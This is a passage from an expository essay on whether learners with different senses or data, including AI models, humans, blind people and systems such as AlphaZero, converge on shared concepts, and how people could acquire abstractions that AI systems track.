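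The same limit affects similarity scores. Suppose each learner represents four independent properties equally strongly. Their CKA is 0.75 if they share three of the four properties and 0.25 if they share only one. Making the learners larger won't change this if they already represent everything they can detect. Discarding the properties that only one learner can detect would raise the score to 1, but each learner would then represent less of the world.

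However, the inequality limits only what Alice and Bob can agree on given their current inputs, and those can change. If Alice describes the bolt to Bob, her description becomes one of his inputs. The inequality also limits agreement about particular events, not general facts. Alice and Bob could record storms on different continents, with no information in common about any single strike, and both discover that storms are more frequent in summer.

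### Recovering what several sensors share

A series of theorems shows when a learner can find the variables that its sensors share. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) considers two versions of one image, such as a photograph and a copy with altered colours. It divides the hidden variables behind the image into *content*, which is the same in both versions, and *style*, which can change, and proves that contrastive training can isolate the content. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extends this to two different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a microphone, each of which also responds to variables of its own. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) then allows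 any number of sensors, with any pattern of overlap between them.

In Yao and colleagues' version, each sensor $k$ produces an observation $x_k$, and an encoder $g_k$ turns it into a short list of numbers. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\sum_{k<k'} \mathbb{E}\,\big\|g_k(x_k)-g_{k'}(x_{k'})\big\| \;-\; \sum_k H\big(g_k(x_k)\big)$$

The first sum is the average distance between different encoders' outputs for the same event. An encoder that included a variable unique to its own sensor would increase this distance, because the other encoders cannot match it. The second sum is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they spread evenly over the available range. It prevents the trivial solution in which every encoder always produces the same output, and it pushes the encoders to include every shared variable. The best solution therefore contains all the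 shared variables and nothing else.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The hidden variables are continuous, and practically every combination of their values can occur.
- Each sensor responds smoothly to the variables that affect it and loses no information about them.
- The sensors observe the same events at the same time.
- The learner has unlimited data, and training finds the best possible solution.

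Even then, the learner recovers the shared variables only up to an invertible transformation. For example, if the shared variables are the height and width of a box, an encoder might output their sum and difference, from which both could be calculated. Two learners could therefore have the same information but divide it differently among their outputs. *Beyond DAGs* (2024) shows how a learner can recover individual variables in a related model, in which the two modalities have separate but linked hidden variables. It also points out that earlier studies tested their theorems mostly in simulations, which can differ greatly from real data.

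The shared variables in these results are an exact natural latent if the variables unique to each sensor are independent of one another once we know the shared ones. The shared variables then mediate between the two observations, and each observation already fixes their values. The translation theorem doesn't cover how a learner would find a natural latent, but contrastive training is a method that works under these assumptions.

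But the method trains the encoders together and rewards them for agreeing. This is a reasonable model of one animal with eyes and ears, but not of a person and a bat that learned separately. The theorems therefore show what two learners could have in common, but they don't show that separate learners will converge on it.

Separate learners may not need many paired observations to discover what they share. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a model by Aho and colleagues that had to match two new words with two new pictures. It compared how similar each new word was to the words in known word-picture pairs with how similar each new picture was to the pictures in those pairs. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known pairs and about 90% of the time with 83. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

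### A patient with three tests

Yao and colleagues illustrate partial overlap with a patient who has an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test. Here is a simplified version with five hidden variables:

| Hidden variable | X-ray | MRI | Blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size of the fracture | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bone density | Yes | No | No |
| Ligament damage | No | Yes | No |
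| Blood sugar | No | No | Yes |

The X-ray and the MRI scan share two variables, inflammation and the size of the fracture. Training on many pairs of these images recovers both variables but may mix them together. The X-ray and the blood test share only inflammation, so training on pairs of X-rays and blood tests isolates it, though perhaps on an unfamiliar scale.

The fracture is harder to isolate because bigger fractures cause more inflammation. If fracture size and inflammation were independent, we could remove the inflammation from the mixture and keep what remained, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will work when they are dependent. A doctor can also tap the bone and listen to how well it carries sound, which depends on its density and on whether it is broken. This test shares only the fracture with the MRI scan, so training on those two would isolate it.

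A new sensor can therefore help a learner separate variables that its other sensors mix together. No amount of training for agreement between the three original tests would recover bone density, ligament damage or blood sugar, however important they are to the patient. A learner has to get each one from the only test that detects it.

Experiments with simulated data mostly agree with the theory. In Daunhawer and colleagues' simulations with two modalities, the encodings explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the shared variables and none of the variation in those unique to one modality. Yao and colleagues got similar results with four sensors and six hidden variables.

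Daunhawer and colleagues also paired computer-generated pictures of objects, such as cows and teapots, with written descriptions. The pictures and descriptions always shared the object's shape and position, and the encoders learned both. The image encoder mostly ignored the object's rotation and the colour of the background, which the text never mentioned. But the text encoder kept some information about phrasing, which had no counterpart in the pictures. A simple classifier was 48% to 80% accurate at identifying which of five kinds of phrase a description used. The researchers attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous variables.

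Many human concepts, such as "cow" and "promise", are discrete too, so this is a significant gap in the theory. Real sensors also lose information, for instance when one object hides another. Daunhawer and colleagues acknowledge that this loss makes the distinction between shared and unshared variables less clear.

### Different formats and different information

In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) generated artificial data for two modalities, each containing some shared variables and some unique ones, and trained a separate network on each modality to predict a label. The label always depended on the same number of variables, but the researchers varied how many of those were shared. They also scrambled the second modality with up to several layers of complicated transformations. The scrambling changed only the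 format and lost no information, much as a sound recording and a picture of its waveform can contain the same information.

When the important information was shared, deeper networks could undo the scrambling and agreed more closely with the network trained on the other modality. Extra depth did not reliably increase agreement when most of that information was unique. The highest CKA any pair of networks reached also fell as the share of unique information rose.

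This distinction matters for Wentworth's claim that learners with different sensors can converge if they are capable enough. A more capable learner can overcome a difference in format, but it can't supply information it never received. The experiment only partly tests the claim, because the networks couldn't explore, build anything or ask questions to get the missing information.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found a similar decline in agreement between image and language models when they deleted letters from captions and replaced pixels with noise. This is weaker evidence, because damaging the inputs removes shared information instead of adding unique information, and makes the inputs unfamiliar to the models.

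They also found that better performance doesn't always come with more agreement. In one task, networks recognised digits from either pictures or recordings of people saying them, which provide nearly the same information. Across networks of different depths, the correlation between accuracy and agreement was 0.94 for the image networks and 0.97 for the audio ones. When the task was to recognise emotions in videos, the correlations were between −0.15 and −0.37. The emotion task is narrow, so neither Huh and colleagues nor Wentworth would have to predict convergence on it. But it shows that networks can improve by using information that is only in their own modality. *To Align or Not to Align* likewise found that forcing two networks to agree can make them worse when most of the useful information is unique to one modality.

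### What blind people know about colour

Blind people are a much better test than small networks, because they are fully general learners who lack a sense most people have. In 1690, John Locke told the story of a blind man who studied hard and announced that he finally understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. As *Aligning sensations* (2026) explains, Locke was arguing that the word could mean nothing to someone who had never seen the colour.

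A learner can *have* the concept of scarlet, which means knowing what kind of property it is and how it relates to other colours. It can *use* the concept to work something out. It can also *perceive* instances of scarlet, for example by picking out a scarlet coat from a row of green ones, and this is the only one of the three abilities that clearly requires sight.

Blind people have concepts of colour. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-year-old blind girl who knew that physical objects have colours and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. It also cites evidence that blind and sighted adults have similar knowledge of which colours resemble each other.

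In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested whether blind people can also use these concepts, running three experiments with 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. Barratt describes the study for the British Psychological Society. The questions covered 54 real objects and some invented ones. Blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but both groups reasoned in much the same way about how colour varies. They thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars, because a banana's colour comes from its nature and a stop sign's has a purpose. They also drew similar conclusions about the invented objects, using only what kind of thing each one was.

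Hauptman and colleagues tested this reasoning further by asking 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects would have. The 60 objects came in pairs with similar shapes. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job, as with a book of fairy tales, but not the other, as with an instruction manual. The researchers averaged the estimates of 40 of the sighted adults and correlated each remaining participant's estimates with that average. The average correlation was 0.72 for the other 19 sighted participants and 0.59 for the blind ones.

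Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them, and by about the same amount. But they explained their answers differently, having reached similar beliefs from different evidence. A sighted participant might mention the fairy-tale books at home, while a blind participant might reason that such books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention.

A text-only version of GPT-4 gave estimates that correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. For the difference in colours within each pair, GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not significantly with those of sighted people (0.23). The correlation between blind and sighted people was 0.51. With only 30 pairs, the gap between 0.23 and 0.51 could easily be due to chance, so the result does not establish that GPT-4 and blind people share something because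 both learn about colour from language.

People can know a fact about colour without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* cites an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. It also describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. So language seems to convey broad distinctions more reliably than fine ones.

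Perceiving instances is another separate ability. In 1688, William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise them by sight when they first gained it. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children, aged 8 to 17, who gained sight through medical treatment. They could tell objects apart visually but couldn't connect what they saw with objects they already knew. Held and colleagues, who studied the children, reported that this connection developed quickly with practice.

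The children already had the concept of a cube, so they apparently lacked only the link between that concept and what they saw. But *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically* reports the philosopher John Schwenkler's objection that they may not yet have been able to see the shapes properly. They could have matched objects by simpler features, such as the number of lines. If so, the experiment shows how hard it is to learn to see, but little about whether touch and sight share a concept of shape.

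The studies of blindness are evidence against the idea that people with different senses must understand the world in entirely different ways. They are weaker evidence that learners converge regardless of what else they share, because blind people learn about colour from a language that sighted people helped to create. Barratt reports that Kim and colleagues think people in the same culture develop similar theories of colour whether or not they can see. The blind and sighted participants differed in sight but shared a language, a culture and all their other senses.

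### What text-only models recover

A language model trained only on text has none of those other senses. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used such models to test which parts of human concepts can be learned from language. The study took about 4,400 words that people had rated on 18 features. Seven features, such as how exciting or pleasant something is, didn't refer directly to the body. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the torso.

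The researchers gave the same instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. For each feature, they checked whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's about as closely as one person's resembled another's. The table shows how many comparisons met this standard:

| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
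|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the body | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Neither text-only model met the standard for any sensory or movement feature. The pattern of results was much the same when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were, so the difference wasn't simply due to sensory words being more concrete. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe bodily movements less often than other things, and that understanding these movements may depend more on having a body.

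To test whether images helped, they measured how closely people's ratings of each feature were related to their ratings of visual experience. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was larger for features more closely related to visual experience. The closeness of that relation explained 70% of the variation in improvement between features, but only 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

Images probably helped GPT-4, but they can't explain all of its improvement over GPT-3.5. People's ratings of taste are almost unrelated to their ratings of vision, yet on taste GPT-4's agreement with individual people fell only 0.05 standard deviations short of people's agreement with each other, compared with 2.79 for GPT-3.5. Gemini, which was also trained on images, fell 5.03 short. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its access to images, and some of the sensory information that GPT-3.5 lacked may have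 been in the text already, where a stronger model could extract it.

These models are several years old, and newer ones are better at rating how words relate to the senses and to social life. Larger models also come closer to human ratings than smaller ones. But researchers have found that when models aren't asked for these associations directly, they still don't use them as people do. In one comparison, no model's responses correlated with people's above 0.37, while the correlation between people was above 0.9. Like the blind participants who could name the colours of fruit but didn't sort by them, the models can report a feature without using it as people do.

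A high rating score also doesn't show that a model reached a concept independently. Its training text comes from people who can see, smell and move, and a model can learn what they say about roses without learning anything else about how roses smell. Ramidi and Scharp extend this objection to the wider evidence that text, images, sound and brain activity have a similar structure. They think the similarity may arise because all the data come from humans.

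### Discovering space by moving

To separate the effect of the world from that of human language, we need learners that have never received human language. *Is There Something Out There?* (Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal, 2003) probably gives the strongest argument for convergence across senses. It considers an agent that receives signals along many input lines and sends commands along many output lines, but starts with no information about what any line is connected to, or even that space exists. The paper shows how the agent could still work out the number of dimensions of the space it lives in.

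The agent first keeps its commands constant. Any inputs that still vary must depend on the outside world, and the rest report on its own body. It then studies small changes in the outside inputs, and counts how many independent ways they can change in three situations:

1. Only the body moves. Call this number $p$.
2. Only the surroundings move. Call this number $e$.
3. Both move. Call this number $b$.

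Some changes can come from either source. If a lamp moves to the left, for instance, the agent can cancel the effect by moving to the left as well. Changes of this kind are counted in both $p$ and $e$ but only once in $b$, so their number is

$$d = p + e - b$$

An imaginary creature with two eyes lives on a flat surface with three lamps. It can move in two directions, turn, and widen its pupils, so $p = 4$. Each lamp can move in two directions, so $e = 6$. When both the creature and the lamps move, the creature's inputs depend on six numbers for the lamps' positions relative to it and one for pupil size, so $b = 7$. This gives $d = 3$, for two directions of movement and one of rotation. Pupil size isn't counted, because no movement of the lamps can undo its effect. In three-dimensional space, the same method gives $d = 6$, for three directions of movement and three of rotation.

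The calculation doesn't depend on the creature having eyes. A creature with several ears, surrounded by three buzzing objects, would also get three. Philipona and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated organisms with arbitrary connections between their bodies and brains, and it recovered the right number. They suggest that the ideas of a body, an environment and objects could come from the same effort to explain, with as few variables as possible, how inputs depend on actions.

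The seeing creature and the hearing one could even live in separate rooms, so that their inputs had no information in common. They would still agree, because the same geometry governs both rooms. So the limit on agreement about particular events doesn't prevent learners from agreeing about the laws behind those events.

The creature needs senses rich enough to register all the changes, the ability to move, and surroundings that sometimes move while it stays still. A learner that only reads text or looks at photographs can't run the procedure itself. The result fits Kulveit's expectation that almost any learner subject to the same physics will discover geometry. But because it concerns a very basic feature of the physical world, it can't show that a learner with different senses would also have concepts like "chair" or "scarlet".

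### The argument from instruments

Wentworth replied to Harwood that people formed concepts of infrared and radio waves without being able to see them, which extends the case to things that a learner's senses miss altogether. In 1800, William Herschel used a prism to split sunlight into colours and measured the temperature of each one. A thermometer placed just beyond the red end, where he could see no light, gave the highest reading. He was able to discover infrared because it affected something he could observe.

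The same reasoning applies to Harwood's system with the black-and-white camera, which is free to explore and interact with the world. If it held a piece of blue glass in front of its lens, blue objects would stay fairly bright while red ones went dark. Nineteenth-century photographers made colour pictures this way, by taking three black-and-white photographs through different filters. A capable system could therefore discover that surfaces differ in a way its camera normally misses.

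One commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* similarly argued that any general intelligence trying to act effectively must be able to understand the same abstractions, whatever senses it begins with. The commenter pointed to deaf and blind people, some of whom learn to understand speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face and throat, a method called Tadoma, and to Helen Keller, who learned to speak without being able to hear. These examples show how much information one sense can take over from another. But Keller had a teacher who could see and knew which concepts to convey, while Herschel had to find infrared without anyone to tell him it was there.

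Instruments get around the limit set by shared information by giving the learner new inputs. For this to work, the missing variable must affect something the learner can already detect. The two kinds of argon in Jaynes's example would fail this condition until someone found whifnium. The learner also needs a reason to look. Herschel was curious about sunlight, but a system that could achieve all its goals with black-and-white vision might never use the glass.

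Even a learner that did investigate might not end up with our concept of blue. It could discover that light has a wavelength and that surfaces reflect some wavelengths better than others, which would be strong evidence for convergence on those physical facts. But human colour categories also depend on the three types of colour-sensitive cell in the human eye. The yellow on a phone screen is a mixture of red and green light, but it looks the same to us as yellow light of a single wavelength. An instrument that measures wavelengths would distinguish the two. A learner without human eyes would have a reason to group them only if it was trying to understand people, just as people had to study bees to learn what their dances mean.

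## When an AI system has data or sensors that humans lack

When an AI system learns from infrared images, spectra or billions of DNA fragments, people, like the black-and-white camera, lack data that the system has. Whether they can share its abstractions depends on how the variables it tracks relate to things they can already observe.

### Three cases

An AI system that runs a greenhouse might have several sensors that its owners lack. Its infrared camera might measure how warm each leaf is, which people could also do with a thermometer. Another sensor might detect a vapour that nobody has described, given off by plants that wilt a week later. A third might detect something that affects nothing people can measure or have recorded, like the difference between Jaynes's two kinds of argon before anyone discovers whifnium.

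| Variable | Can people acquire the abstraction? | Steps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, but measured in a new way | They already have it | Compare the system's readings with the old measurement | A set of cases measured both ways |
| New, with effects people can observe | Yes | Find what the readings predict, rule out other explanations, then build an instrument or learn from examples | Grows quickly as the effects get weaker |
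| New, with no effects people can detect or have recorded | Not from their own observations | Wait for a new instrument, or rely on the system's reports | Unknown |

In the second case, suppose the system reports its vapour readings and people look for a correlation $r$ with wilting. To have a good chance of finding it, they need roughly $8/r^2$ plants, which is about 30 if the correlation is 0.5, 800 if it is 0.1 and 80,000 if it is 0.01. So people may be unable in practice to learn about a variable with very weak effects, although they could in principle.

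In the third case, people can learn something about what the system detects once it acts on it. If it moves some pots to another shelf whenever its third sensor gives a high reading, people can see the pots move and form a concept of "whatever makes the system move the pots", but they can't check whether a reading is right. A second system with a sensor of a different design would help. If the two systems chose the same pots without communicating, a fault in one sensor would be an unlikely explanation for the readings.

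### Galaxies seen by models trained on photographs

Astronomy is a good test of the first case because astronomers already have estimates of many of the quantities that determine how a galaxy looks. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared eleven families of models, with about 15 million to 28 billion adjustable parameters. Only two had learned mainly from astronomical data. AstroPT learned from images of galaxies, and Specformer learned from spectra, which record how much light arrives at each wavelength. The rest had learned from ordinary photographs, videos or captioned images, which may have included a few galaxies.

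The researchers gave the image models pictures of 45,000 galaxies from two instruments. Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), on a telescope in Hawaii, records mostly visible light, and the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) records infrared. They then fitted linear formulas that predicted three quantities from each model's representations: redshift (how far the expansion of the universe has stretched the galaxy's light), the total mass of its stars, and how fast it forms new stars relative to that mass. Here is the share of the variation between galaxies that the formulas explained for the largest AstroPT and for the largest V-JEPA 2, which learned from video and photographs:

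| Quantity | V-JEPA 2, HSC | V-JEPA 2, JWST | AstroPT, HSC | AstroPT, JWST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mass of stars | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Relative rate of star formation | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The model trained on everyday scenes did at least as well as the one trained on galaxies. The differences between the instruments also make physical sense. Infrared light comes mostly from long-lived stars and passes through dust more easily, so it is a better guide to mass, while visible and ultraviolet light reveals more about recent star formation.

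Borrell and colleagues also measured how well the representations agreed, correcting for chance as Gröger and colleagues had done. Models that predicted the physical quantities better shared more nearest neighbours with other models, but their CKA scores showed no consistent trend. The same was true when they compared HSC images with spectra of the same galaxies. Because the image models weren't trained on spectra, nor Specformer on images, the researchers conclude that the agreement must come from the galaxies.

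That is probably right, but the agreement is very weak. The image models and Specformer shared only 0.5% to 1.4% of their ten nearest neighbours, or about one neighbour for every ten galaxies. The test was hard because the collection held 18,600 galaxies, so chance would produce only about 0.05%. Collection size also explains why HSC images, oddly, agreed more with JWST images (7% to 16%) than with images from another ground-based survey (0.6% to 3.8%). The first comparison used 1,670 galaxies and the second used 102,000.

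To test whether physical information contributes to the agreement, researchers took 21 pairs of image models and removed the directions that encoded the three physical quantities. Neighbour overlap fell by an average of 7%, whereas removing the same number of random directions raised it by 7%. CKA fell by 21% but didn't change in the random control. The physical quantities therefore account for some of the agreement, but most of the overlap remained without them.

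The evidence that agreement increases with model size is weaker. Agreement rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons, but it usually fell in the DINOv3 family. The researchers suggest that the smaller DINOv3 models were learning to imitate one large model instead of converging with the others. They left that family out of most later tests, which made the remaining pattern look more consistent.

Human choices also affect the quantities in these tests. Telescopes can detect distant galaxies only if they are bright, so the distant galaxies in a survey tend to be massive. Borrell and colleagues attribute the link between redshift and mass in the models mainly to this selection. Zhao and Ting (2026) point out in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* that many of the reference values astronomers use come from fitting a physical model to the data, so a network can score well by reproducing that model's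 errors. The masses in Borrell and colleagues' study came from such a fit, so the study has this problem too, as does the comparison of models of molecules and materials.

### Combining the models

If each model gives an imperfect view of the same galaxy, combining them should give a better one. In a follow-up paper, *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) put the representations of 22 image models from eight families on a common scale, joined them and kept the 1,024 directions that captured most of what the models had in common. This took minutes and used no labels. The combined representation beat all 22 models on 19 of 21 measures. From JWST images, it explained 66% of the variation in redshift, compared with 57% for the best single model.

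Smith and Sourav see combining models as a practical use of the Platonic hypothesis. The average score over six tests rose from 0.50 with two models to 0.59 with eight and 0.62 with all 22. For a given number of models, choosing them from different families worked better than choosing at random. But these gains also show how far the models are from convergence, since combining models that had all learned the same thing would bring no benefit.

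For HSC images, each of the 22 models encoded redshift and mass in partly opposite directions, although massive galaxies in the sample tend to have high redshifts. The two directions pointed the same way only in the combined representation. This is in some tension with the earlier claim that the arrangement of these directions within the models matches known astrophysics. It also shows that models can agree on an arrangement that physicists would not expect.

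### Reading a known category from medical images

Medical models can likewise detect familiar variables in data where people can't see them. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* cites networks that estimate a person's age, sex, blood pressure and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina. Doctors can check each of these predictions by other means, but they may still not know which features of the retina the network uses.

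Neural networks can predict a patient's race from medical scans, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported, and tested them on scans from other hospitals as well. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a racial group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

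Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue:

- Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density gave 0.54, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65.
- Hiding the brightest parts of the X-rays, such as bone, made little difference.
- One ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole image.
- The networks could still do well after a filter had left no anatomy that a person could make out, and they beat chance on images of only 4 by 4 pixels.

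No single cue explained the network's performance, but many weak cues together might. If 200 independent cues were each as weak as body-mass index, and their values followed bell curves, combining them would give an AUC of about 0.96. Radiologists may be unable to see what the network detects because it is spread across many differences that are each too small to notice.

Later studies support an explanation of this kind but don't settle the matter. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of age and sex worked at other hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The networks seemed to be predicting race indirectly, through other characteristics that differ between groups of patients. The X-ray result may have a different explanation, because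 it held up at other hospitals and after the researchers had accounted for the obvious characteristics. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

Race is a social category that people already had, but they lack the variable, or the mixture of variables, that connects it to the scan. The same system can therefore belong to the first case in what it predicts and to the second in how it predicts it.

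### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess system, is a clearer example of the second case. It became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without training on any human games. People can't observe its internal variables, but they can see its moves and who wins.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract concepts that people didn't have and teach them to four of the world's best players, all current or former world champions. Their method had four stages:

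1. AlphaZero looks ahead by exploring many possible sequences of moves. The researchers compared its preferred sequence from a position with others it had rejected, and searched for a small set of internal units whose weighted activity was higher throughout the preferred one. They treated each such set of weights as a candidate concept.
2. They found other positions in which the same weights favoured AlphaZero's choice, and used some of them to teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if the weaker version hadn't known it and could learn to apply it to new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
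3. They checked whether the concept was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's representations of its own games than from its representations of human games. This removed 27% of the remaining candidates.
4. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers never named or described the concepts to the players, who had to learn them from examples. In one puzzle, most players would have moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, to tempt the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the good square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The players knew each of these ideas separately, but one called their use in such positions "not natural".

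| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the players went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

This is good evidence that experts can learn something from AlphaZero's internal variables, but it's weaker evidence that they acquired the particular concepts. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Seeing a few surprising solutions may have prompted the players to look for surprising moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so a player could improve by learning its style.

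Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed the filters, and these were concepts that a weaker player could learn from a few examples. The players' success therefore shows little about the rest. Some of those may have been useless or already familiar, and others too hard to teach.

When teaching does work, it can take much less training than discovery. After a short course on one concept, the weaker version of AlphaZero handled that concept as well as it would have after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of learning from its own games.

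### A marker for Alzheimer's disease

In biology, researchers have used a model's internal features to choose what to measure. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, describes one case in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The work was on Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA. Dying cells release DNA fragments into the blood, and a classifier built on Pleiades could use them to detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire wanted to find out how the classifier did this.

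The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragment. This was surprising because earlier research on Alzheimer's had concentrated on methylation, the chemical tags attached to DNA. Length is a biologically plausible marker. DNA winds around protein spools, and a fragment from one spool and its connecting stretch of DNA is typically 167 letters long, so unusual lengths can reflect how a cell packed its DNA and how it died.

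Goodfire then built a simple statistical test using only fragment lengths. It used data from 81 people to choose the test's measurements and tried the test on 25 others from a separate study. The AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a test based on methylation, and combining all the kinds of measurement raised the AUC to 0.84. The combined test did no better than chance at identifying Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting general damage to the nervous system.

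With only 25 people, these numbers are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. To check for this kind of error in astronomy, Zhao and Ting recommend testing on data from an instrument or population that is new to the model, and the same check would work here. The 25 people came from a separate study, but a convincing test would need many more people, at several hospitals.

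The discovery was also easy to translate, because biologists could already measure fragment length and had used it to look for cancer. Only its connection with Alzheimer's was new. A feature that matched nothing biologists already knew would be much harder to understand, and there may be many of these. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, catalogued more than 107,000 features in two models of gene activity in single cells. Depending on the model and layer, between 29% and 59% of the features matched an entry in a biological database. The others could be undiscovered biology, quirks of the measurements or noise. Even the matches mostly concerned genes that are active together, and there was little sign that the models had learned which genes control which.

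### Translating without paired examples

All of these comparisons relied on paired data, such as an image and a spectrum of the same galaxy, or a scan and the patient's record. Translating between two learners would be harder if nobody knew which of their internal states corresponded.

Distances alone are sometimes enough to translate between two representations without paired examples. Suppose Alice and Bob each represent the same three towns as unlabelled points on a map. If the distances between the towns are 3, 4 and 5 kilometres, there's only one way to match Alice's points with Bob's. If all three distances are equal, there are six ways, and the distances don't determine which is correct. Translation without pairs therefore works only if the two representations have the same structure and that structure is irregular enough to match in only one way.

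Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* to translate between text models. They trained a translator on model A's embeddings (representations) of one set of texts and model B's embeddings of a different set. Its translations had to be indistinguishable from B's real embeddings, translating to B and back had to return the original embedding, and nearby texts had to stay close together. For the best pairs of models, the cosine similarity between the translations and B's own embeddings of the same texts reached 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The method could also match up more than 8,000 shuffled texts without a mistake.

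This assumes that both models arrange texts in nearly the same way, and that the two sets of texts cover similar topics in similar proportions. Both assumptions are plausible for models that learn from human writing, but much less so for an image model and a spectrum model that share one neighbour for every ten galaxies.

Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory that doesn't need similar geometry, in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. Suppose we want to translate the clicks of sperm whales into English. We have many recordings $x_1, \dots, x_m$, a set of possible translators $f_\theta$, and an estimate $\rho$ of how plausible any English text is, perhaps from a language model. We choose the translator whose output is most plausible overall:

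$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^m \log \rho\big(f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

This can work because a wrong translator will eventually produce nonsense. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ wrong translators, each of which produces nonsense for 10% of messages, independently from one message to the next. The probability that a wrong translator gets through $m$ messages without producing nonsense is $0.9^m$, so after 700 messages the expected number left is about 0.01.

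Goldwasser and colleagues prove bounds for two simplified models of language and find that errors become rarer as the language gets more complex and as its speakers have more in common with us. If whales had only two calls and used them equally often, swapping their translations might never produce nonsense. The theory concerns how much data we would need but doesn't provide a fast way to search through $2^{100}$ translators.

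This method assumes that one of the candidate translators is right, so English must be able to express what the whales mean, at least in a roundabout way. The correct translations must also seem plausible to us. A message about food or danger could meet both conditions, but one about something people have never detected would probably meet neither. The method might then select a wrong translation that seems more plausible.

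Both methods can show that two learners already have corresponding concepts, but neither can give a learner a concept it lacks. If the greenhouse system distinguishes two kinds of plant that look identical to us, a faithful translation into our concepts will use the same name for both.

### Systems that generate their own experience

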